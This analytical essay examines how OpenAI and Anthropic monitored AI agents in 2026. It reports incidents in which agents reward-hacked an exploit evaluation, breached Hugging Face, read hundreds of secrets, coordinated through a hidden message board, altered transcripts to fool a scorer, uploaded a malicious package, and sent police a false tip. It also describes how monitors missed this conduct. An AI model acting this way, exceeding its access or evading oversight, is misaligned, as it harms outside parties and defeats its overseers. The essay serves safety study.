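In March 2026, OpenAI described its monitor for internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor is a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reads the full record of a coding session after it ends, including the instructions, the agent's messages and written reasoning, the tools it used and what they returned. The monitor gives each suspicious session a category and a severity level, and people see only the sessions it flags.

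In five months, OpenAI's monitor read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. In one case OpenAI described, an agent kept trying to get past an access restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this. Rewording them made such behaviour less frequent but did not end it.

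A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, or fewer than one per 10,000 sessions. One or two people could probably review that many, so the monitor's threshold seems to have limited reviews more than reviewers' time did. OpenAI may have been able to lower the threshold for sessions that touched critical assets.

The monitor finished its review within 30 minutes of the end of a session, so the delay before an alert depended on the session's length. If an agent misused a key ten minutes into a six-hour session, the alert could arrive more than six hours after the misuse. OpenAI wanted to shorten the delay and eventually check some actions before they execute.

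### Employees' reports and the miss rate

The monitor also flagged every session that employees had reported separately, and some that nobody had reported. This doesn't show how much misbehaviour it missed. As GovAI points out, matching employees' reports is weak evidence that the monitor catches most misbehaviour if employees notice only the obvious cases.

Suppose agents misuse their access in 100 sessions, of which 20 are conspicuous and 80 show few signs of misuse. Employees report 10 of the conspicuous sessions. The monitor flags all 20 conspicuous sessions and 8 of the others. It catches every session that employees reported but misses 72 of the 100.

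The number of reports matters too. If employees reported only ten incidents and the monitor had flagged all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of the kind of misbehaviour that employees notice, at 95% confidence.

A better test is to insert known misuse, as the red team did for PRODIGAL. OpenAI and Anthropic use synthetic attacks, constructed records of an agent doing something harmful, and count how many the monitor flags. OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. However, OpenAI said the test was easier than real work in several respects, and that it could not yet measure the miss rate on real traffic with confidence.

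GovAI makes a different criticism, that Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks the later filters pass on to a human reviewer. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks, a filter keeps 70% of those, and reviewers recognise 60% of what they see, the whole process catches about 38%. GovAI wants developers to publish the share of attacks retained at each stage, the delay before detection, and the share of agents' output that they monitor in each type of deployment. Separate results for each type of asset would also be useful, because a monitor that catches 90% of all attacks could still miss most misuse of credentials.

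### What the coverage figures leave out

In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage, mainly in bespoke or local setups. In July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding rather than research workloads. The high coverage of coding agents was therefore little help with research workloads.

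An outside estimate of coverage was much lower. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise inside OpenAI by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had access to OpenAI's code, the monitor's instructions and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports METR's estimate that roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic was monitored. That leaves 6% to 25% unmonitored, at least 60 times OpenAI's figure for unmonitored traffic. Both estimates may be right, since OpenAI counted coding agents in standard deployments and METR seems to have counted a wider range of agents. METR's estimate also describes the system up to 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it by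 then.

The exercise also revealed several new weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI has told METR that it fixed all the ones that affect its production safeguards, but METR has not checked. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that developers should treat the systems that record and display agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure. Agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their logs and reasoning, but that evidence is useful only if the record is intact.

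Neither coverage figure measures what the unmonitored agents could reach. A gap of 6% would hardly matter if those agents only formatted documents, but a gap of 0.1% could be serious if it included agents with access to model weights. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists among Anthropic's disclosures an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, which sounds more like the second case. Instead of these coverage figures, developers could publish the share of accesses to critical assets that a monitor reviews.

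### OpenAI's alert rules after July 2026

After the intrusion, OpenAI extended its monitoring to training and evaluation, aiming to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It also set rules for responding to flags. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those for violations of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If the staff can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

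Under this rule, staff can stop something without first establishing that it is harmful. Suppose pausing an evaluation costs $5,000 and, if the activity is harmful, has a 50% chance of preventing a $10 million loss. The pause is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above one in 1,000. If experts still can't explain an apparent violation of a critical boundary after half an hour, the probability of harm is very likely above that threshold.

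Under this rule, an agent can still do harm for an hour after the monitor flags it if notification and review each take the full 30 minutes. Stopping an agent can also take much longer than detecting it. Rein cites an OpenAI incident report in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing its behaviour three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. In its report on the July intrusion, OpenAI said it was working on tools to halt evaluations quickly, including when nobody answers a page.

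OpenAI also says that if its new monitor had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible because the agents were active for days. But OpenAI made the estimate after learning what the agents had done, and it gave no false positive rate. The rate matters because a sufficiently sensitive monitor would flag any past incident, along with a great deal of harmless work.

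A page would have helped only if staff had acted on it. On 27 June, a security tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity linked to the same type of evaluation. Responders investigated, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The new pause rule might have led to a different decision.

Even if the estimate is right, it applies to an attack that took many steps over several days, not to a leak after a single read.

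### Anthropic's real-time classifier

Anthropic had its own incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Its response relies more on blocking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that checks whether an agent is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to leave it, or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. If so, the classifier blocks the action before it executes, ends the task and alerts a person.

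Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, tells a blocked agent the reason and lets it try something else. Ending the task means that a false positive loses the whole run, but it also stops the agent from looking for a way around the block. That seems a sensible tradeoff in an evaluation, where a lost run wastes some computing and an escape could harm other companies.

Anthropic built a similar classifier for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It modified this version to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the monitor. The theory of inspection games predicts such an incentive when an agent can adapt to its inspector. The company also extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

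Human reviewers at Anthropic also dismissed as false positives some of the flags that automated monitors had raised about faulty training environments, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss. Like OpenAI's pause rule, this means reviewers need more evidence to let something continue.

### A search of 481 million transcripts

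Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It then had to search its records for cases it had missed, and a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that the scan had left out, which contained a fourth incident.

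According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed these in the second. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

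The filter made the search affordable. If, for illustration, each review by Claude cost one cent, the second stage would cost $92,000, compared with $4.8 million to review everything. But a filter can only select from the transcripts it receives. The first scan missed the fourth incident because it did not include that incident's transcripts, so a better classifier would not have found it. Auditors have the same problem with unrecorded debts, so they look for them in a separate source.

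The result is good evidence about incidents that involved the internet, because these usually leave addresses in a transcript. It is much weaker evidence about misuse of an internal credential or a harmful edit to oversight code, since neither has to involve an outside address. The search found all four known incidents, but that is a small sample, and Anthropic knew what it was looking for. Even without that knowledge, finding four out of four would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 53%.

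The other 472 million transcripts could still contain about 4,700 incidents even if reviewers sampled 300,000 of them at random and found none. For events this rare, additional filters would probably be more useful than random sampling. One could select every transcript in which an agent touched a signing key or changed monitoring code.

### Monitors tested on past incidents

Anthropic also tested which of its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. These monitors included auto mode and the offline monitor it uses to look for sabotage and unusual recklessness.

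| Model in the incident | Auto mode | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Blocks 66% of actions | Flags about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Blocks 55% of actions | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | Blocks 7% of actions | Flags the incident |

The offline monitor did worst on the incident that concerns Anthropic most, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The monitor classified the actions as permitted because Mythos 5's written reasoning described its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions instead of 1%.

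A malicious package in a simulation can't hurt anyone, so the agent had in effect set the monitor's estimate of the possible loss to zero. Information about the stakes should come from a source that the agent doesn't write, such as an asset inventory or a record of network connections.

Reasoning can still be valuable evidence. The monitor caught the research model's incident only because the model wrote in its reasoning that it had caused harm. A developer could run the monitor once with the reasoning and once without it, and use the higher score. That would probably have caught all three incidents, but it would also produce more false positives.

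Auto mode did worst on the research model. Anthropic suggests this was because the session looked unusually like a regular security exercise, which auto mode had instructions to allow. The model's commands were low-signature actions because they suited the exercise, even though some of the systems it was attacking belonged to outsiders.

Each of Anthropic's incidents involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, which would have given even a monitor with a low flag rate many chances to catch the misuse. Good results on these incidents are therefore weak evidence that a monitor would catch misuse that takes only one step.

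Anthropic reports that its new real-time classifier reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, but it built the classifier after they happened. Another set of classifiers, which stops customers from using Claude for cyberattacks, would have blocked all three incidents almost immediately. Anthropic doesn't use those in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much of the intended work.

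### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk is low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

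The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not inspect the monitoring system. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Outsiders can't check the withheld examples. Still, because Anthropic could have suppressed the review, a critical finding is more credible than a favourable one would have been.

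If limited capabilities are the main protection, the argument for low risk weakens with each more capable model unless monitoring also improves.

### Whether the asset changes an alert's priority

The published descriptions say far more about suspicious behaviour than about the assets involved.

| Monitor | What raises the priority | Role of the asset | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Category and severity of the behaviour | None described | Miss rate on real traffic |
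| OpenAI, after July 2026 | Severe behaviour, including violations of a critical security boundary | Indirect, through the boundary | Which boundaries are critical |
| Anthropic's real-time classifier | Probing or leaving a test environment, or unexpected internet access | Indirect, through the boundary | Miss and false positive rates |
| Anthropic's transcript search | Signs of internet access, then Claude's review | Only whether the agent could reach outside systems | Miss rate |
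| Anthropic's offline monitor | Signs of sabotage or recklessness | None described | Share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers |

A security boundary is a partial substitute for the value of an asset, because companies put boundaries around things they want to protect. It works well when honest agents have no reason to cross the boundary, but it doesn't help when an agent is allowed to read a signing key or edit a logging rule, since the agent is already inside. After the intrusion, OpenAI was developing further alert triggers that also describe behaviour, such as attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

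Developers may protect their most valuable assets in other ways. Anthropic's report discusses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones, and it lists model weight security under blocking measures rather than offline monitoring. Anthropic also uses software to review changes to infrastructure code before they take effect, which could protect some oversight code. These controls may matter more than the order of an alert queue, but they don't help a reviewer decide which alert to read first.

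Some of the new measures depend on what an agent touches. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to give their monitor a list of the systems in scope for an exercise, and to end the run if the agent acts outside it. With an accurate list, such a monitor could have stopped the research model even though its commands looked normal. OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires, which work like decoy assets. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity involving the identities and permissions of an internal service, which led OpenAI to discover its agents' role in the intrusion.

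An existing monitor could take an asset's value into account without overwhelming reviewers. Suppose OpenAI's monitor checks 200,000 sessions a day, which is consistent with the March figures, and 1% of them touch a critical asset. Reviewers would see only those of the 2,000 in which the monitor detects something slightly odd, but too minor to trigger an alert on its own, since sending them all would be impractical. If that were 1% of the 2,000, reviewers would get 20 extra sessions a day on top of the seven or so moderate alerts. Anthropic's offline monitor sends only about 50 sessions a week to human reviewers, so a similar rule there would also multiply a small workload. Either company could probably handle the increase with another reviewer or two.

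## Reports of AI agent incidents in 2026

Incident reports describe how staff handled real alerts about AI agents, including alerts they set aside. The most detailed is OpenAI's account of the weeks around its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face. Most of the agents involved were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model must find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment that should have had no access to the internet, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Agents could install software packages from an internal server, and many shared one login for it. They discovered they could also use the server to leave each other messages.

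### Four signals from May to July

According to OpenAI, its staff received four signals before they stopped the agents.

| Signal | How conspicuous | Asset concerned | How staff rated it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May: a team sees an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Low | Package server and the sandbox's isolation | Not reported | No reported response |
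| 27 June: alert about a scan of the internal network | Moderate | Research network | No need to stop the run | The evaluation continued |
| 5 July: alert after the package server fails | High | Package server | Security incident | Staff rebuilt the server, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July: alert about unusual identity-related calls | Low to moderate | Identities and permissions of the package server | Unexpected agent behaviour, with no known link to Hugging Face | Staff stopped the runs that day |

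The messages in May were low-signature actions. An agent in a training run couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a note asking whether any other agent had it, and others soon did the same. The agents used the login that OpenAI had given them and exploited no flaw, so each note looked like normal use of the server. A team at OpenAI noticed anyway, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or how much it mattered.

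A network scan is easier to notice, but an agent in a hacking test might well run one, so the 27 June alert was fairly weak evidence by itself. In a more serious event the evening before, agents had gained administrator control of the package server and created two accounts. OpenAI reports no alert about that event, and its responders found out nine days later.

They found out because heavy use by the agents had crashed the server. The crash was the most conspicuous of the four signals and probably the easiest to repair. While investigating it, the responders found an unauthorised account and signs of administrator-level control. They took the server offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. They also removed the shared login from new workloads and reported the flaw to the server's developer. These steps dealt with the server but did very little about the agents' behaviour.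 Agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, within a day or so of the restart.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no alert from this period. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know for a week that its own agents were responsible.

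All three automated alerts fell on a weekend, when a company usually has the fewest people available to investigate. OpenAI doesn't say whether this affected its response.

The history of these alerts comes from OpenAI itself, which hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. The independent investigators examined the agents' behaviour, but not how OpenAI investigated or responded.

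### The decision of 27 June

On 27 June, responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move through the network. They apparently didn't know about the new administrator accounts, and nobody knew what would happen in July, so a fair assessment of their response has to leave both out.

To apply the expected-loss rule, suppose pausing the evaluation for a day would have cost $50,000, having an engineer inspect the package server would have cost $500, and either step would have had a 50% chance of preventing the loss. These figures are invented, as OpenAI has not published any. The table shows how likely a loss had to be to justify each step.

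| What responders think is at risk | Possible loss | Pause is worthwhile above | Inspection is worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downtime on the package server | $100,000 | 100% | 1% |
| Other systems on the research network | $2 million | 5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Systems outside the company | $10 million | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |

Whether to pause depended mostly on what the responders thought the agents could reach. Letting the run continue was reasonable if they considered only the package server. But the server connected many workloads, and the responders had just seen agents use it to move through the network, so the second row was closer to what they knew. The third row would have seemed realistic to anyone who had heard about the unauthorised internet access in May.

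Even then, a careful person might have put the probability below 1%, because the test asked the agents to hack and, according to OpenAI, no group of AI agents was known to have attacked without authorisation before the July intrusion. On that evidence, the decision whether to pause was close.

Spending $500 to inspect the server was justified if the chance of a serious loss was at least one in 2,000. That threshold is very low, given that agents OpenAI meant to isolate from one another were communicating through a server that much of the research environment relied on. The responders did investigate, but OpenAI does not describe a closer look at the server before it crashed. A closer look might have revealed the administrator accounts. That argument relies on hindsight, but the inspection was worth $500 even without it.

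The number of similar alerts also matters, but OpenAI doesn't give it. If cybersecurity evaluations set off 100 such alerts in a year, pausing for every alert would cost $5 million in total, while inspecting would cost $50,000. A June alert that looks like an obvious warning in August may have been one of many similar alerts at the time.

A pause may not have prevented much either. On 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it, a far stronger response than pausing one run, but agents got around the new restrictions within days. If a pause had only a 10% chance of preventing a $10 million loss, the probability needed to justify it would rise from 1% to 5%. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. That is true of the signals together, but it's less clear that this signal should have stopped the evaluation.

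The observation in May, the alert of 27 June and the crash all involved the package server, but different people dealt with them at different times. The signals would have been more persuasive together. A running total for the server would have shown the earlier evidence to whoever was on call on 27 June. Because the events had a common cause, the total would have had to avoid counting them as independent.

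### 956 secrets

The 19 July alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, which was 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stores passwords and keys. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert and almost three hours after the agents read the secrets.

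The alert therefore came early enough to prevent the reads, but the response came too late. Under a later OpenAI rule, staff are expected to pause what they can't explain within 30 minutes of a page. That rule could have stopped the runs by about 13:00 if it had covered this alert. It is uncertain whether it would have, because the connection with ExploitGym emerged only during the investigation.

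A single read from a service that stores secrets is a low-signature action, because software fetches secrets from it all day. Hundreds of reads with the same stolen credentials are much easier to notice, and counting the reads made with each credential would probably reveal them. But a count treats all 956 secrets alike, even though some were far more sensitive than others, including the master keys of the package server and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool, apparently the same tool that had raised the alert that morning.

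OpenAI doesn't report any use of the sensor credentials. It also doesn't say what they permit, which determines their value. If they would have let an agent interfere with the sensors, OpenAI could have missed anything it relies on the tool to detect. An inventory that listed them as ordinary passwords would then understate their value. An owner who discovers that an agent has read such credentials has to replace them and check the tool's recent records against another source.

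On 13 July, agents took the signing key for the package server's administrator access. Six days later, agents running a different model found key material that the earlier ones had left behind and used it to become administrators again. A monitor could have connected the two events by keeping a total for the key instead of a separate total for each agent, but only if the owner knew that somebody had taken the key.

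### The false police tip

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Claude filled in a form to indicate that it might have information about a listed case.

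The website's filter, not an Anthropic safeguard, marked the tip as spam. The website never forwarded it, so no detective spent time on it. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after Claude sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the submission, and until then the police did not know that an AI model had sent it.

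Submitting a form is one of the most ordinary actions an agent can take on the web. A list of Anthropic's critical assets would include credentials, model weights and oversight code, but not a police department's tip line. If the company had sampled actions by the value of its own assets at risk, it would have given this submission a value of zero and never selected it. The submission could still have harmed detectives and a victim's family.

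*LatentRiskBench* recommends auditing actions with external side effects as they happen, which would have covered this form. A monitor should therefore consider side effects as well as the value of the company's assets. The owner could assign a small minimum value to every submission to an outside website, and a much larger one if the recipient is a police force, court, hospital or emergency service. If agents submit 100,000 forms a week and one in a thousand goes to such a recipient, reviewers or a lightweight automated check would have 100 to examine. The check would have to block each form until someone approved it, because an agent can't reliably take back a tip.

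Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases from ordinary tasks, including some where Claude obtained data that a website required a token or a fee to access. Some cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic notified each agency. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the known cases minimal and rates them much less severe than its cybersecurity incidents. That assessment seems right for the cases the paper lists, but the tip was harmless partly by luck.

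*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. A Korean-language summary of Anthropic's report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have avoided some of the failures. Clear instructions also help the monitor, because it can check the agent's actions against them. If the task says "fill in the form but don't submit it", the monitor can see that a submission breaks the instructions, but "perform an example task on this page" gives it no basis for that judgment.

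### Failures to detect and failures to act

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. These failures need different remedies.

| Event | Failure to detect | Failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access in May | No, a team saw both | Yes |
| Administrator accounts created on 26 June | Yes, for nine days | No |
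| Alert of 27 June | No | Partly, since staff investigated but looked no further |
| Crash of 5 July | No | Partly, since staff repaired the server but restarted the evaluations |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | Yes, until 20 July | No |
| Reading of 956 secrets | No, an alert came first | Partly, since the response took hours |
| False police tip | Yes, for over two months | No |
| Anthropic's fourth cybersecurity incident | Yes, from January to August | No |

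Better weights would have helped most with the missed events. People rarely create administrator accounts on a server that agents share, so a company can handle an alert for each one. On 27 June, better weights would have helped only if the responders had known what the server gave access to. Better weights would not have helped with the May observation, because the team that made it had already seen the behaviour and needed to tell someone with authority.

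More sensitive monitoring could even have made the failures to act worse by adding to the alerts that staff set aside. OpenAI has since tried to address these failures by clarifying who may pause an activity and which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate.

### What the agents were trying to do

Both companies say their agents were mainly trying to complete their tasks. OpenAI attributes the intrusion to reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the designers didn't intend. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is good evidence about motive because it doesn't depend on what the agents wrote about themselves.

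OpenAI found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board. Developers can often tell which tasks no model has solved, so a monitor could raise its estimate of p for agents that have spent hours on such tasks and lower it for the rest.

The base rate also depends on the setting. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers use. A company that estimated the base rate from customers' sessions could therefore badly underestimate the rate in research evaluations.

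To better understand the agents' reasons, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues found that they could already produce valid answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented that check.

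These agents expected a check and put great effort into dealing with it. They researched how to alter their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small alterations. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. It also found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. The agents seem to have cared about whatever affected their score, so agents could make similar efforts against a monitor whose verdicts affect the score.

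Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are approximate. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say that any redactions important to their conclusions are noted in it.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it disclosed in October to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Anthropic says that in its earlier cybersecurity incidents, the models pursued nothing beyond their assigned exercises and in some cases tried to stop the task. Each model worked alone, and none tried to conceal what it had done. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked.

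An agent with a harmless motive can still cause a large loss. The agents at OpenAI were trying to get a passing score and ended up with a signing key and 956 secrets. A monitor that checked only for hostile intent would have rated much of their reasoning as an effort to finish the job.

### Deliberate and patient misuse

None of these reports describes an agent that waited for weeks and then misused a critical asset once. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because such misuse would be the least likely to be reported. By contrast, the OpenAI agents crashed a server and exchanged thousands of messages a day, and much of what investigators know about their motives comes from the agents' openly written reasoning.

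Suppose careless agents cause 20 incidents and patient ones cause another 20, and companies discover half of the careless incidents but only 5% of the patient ones. The published record would then contain about ten careless incidents and one patient incident, and there is a 36% chance it would contain none of the patient ones.

Collections of incidents also can't show how common any kind of misuse is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, of which 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. These proportions depend more on how much each company publishes than on how its agents behave. For the cases of cheating in its own evaluations, METR quickly reviewed more than 100 and included those it found most interesting.
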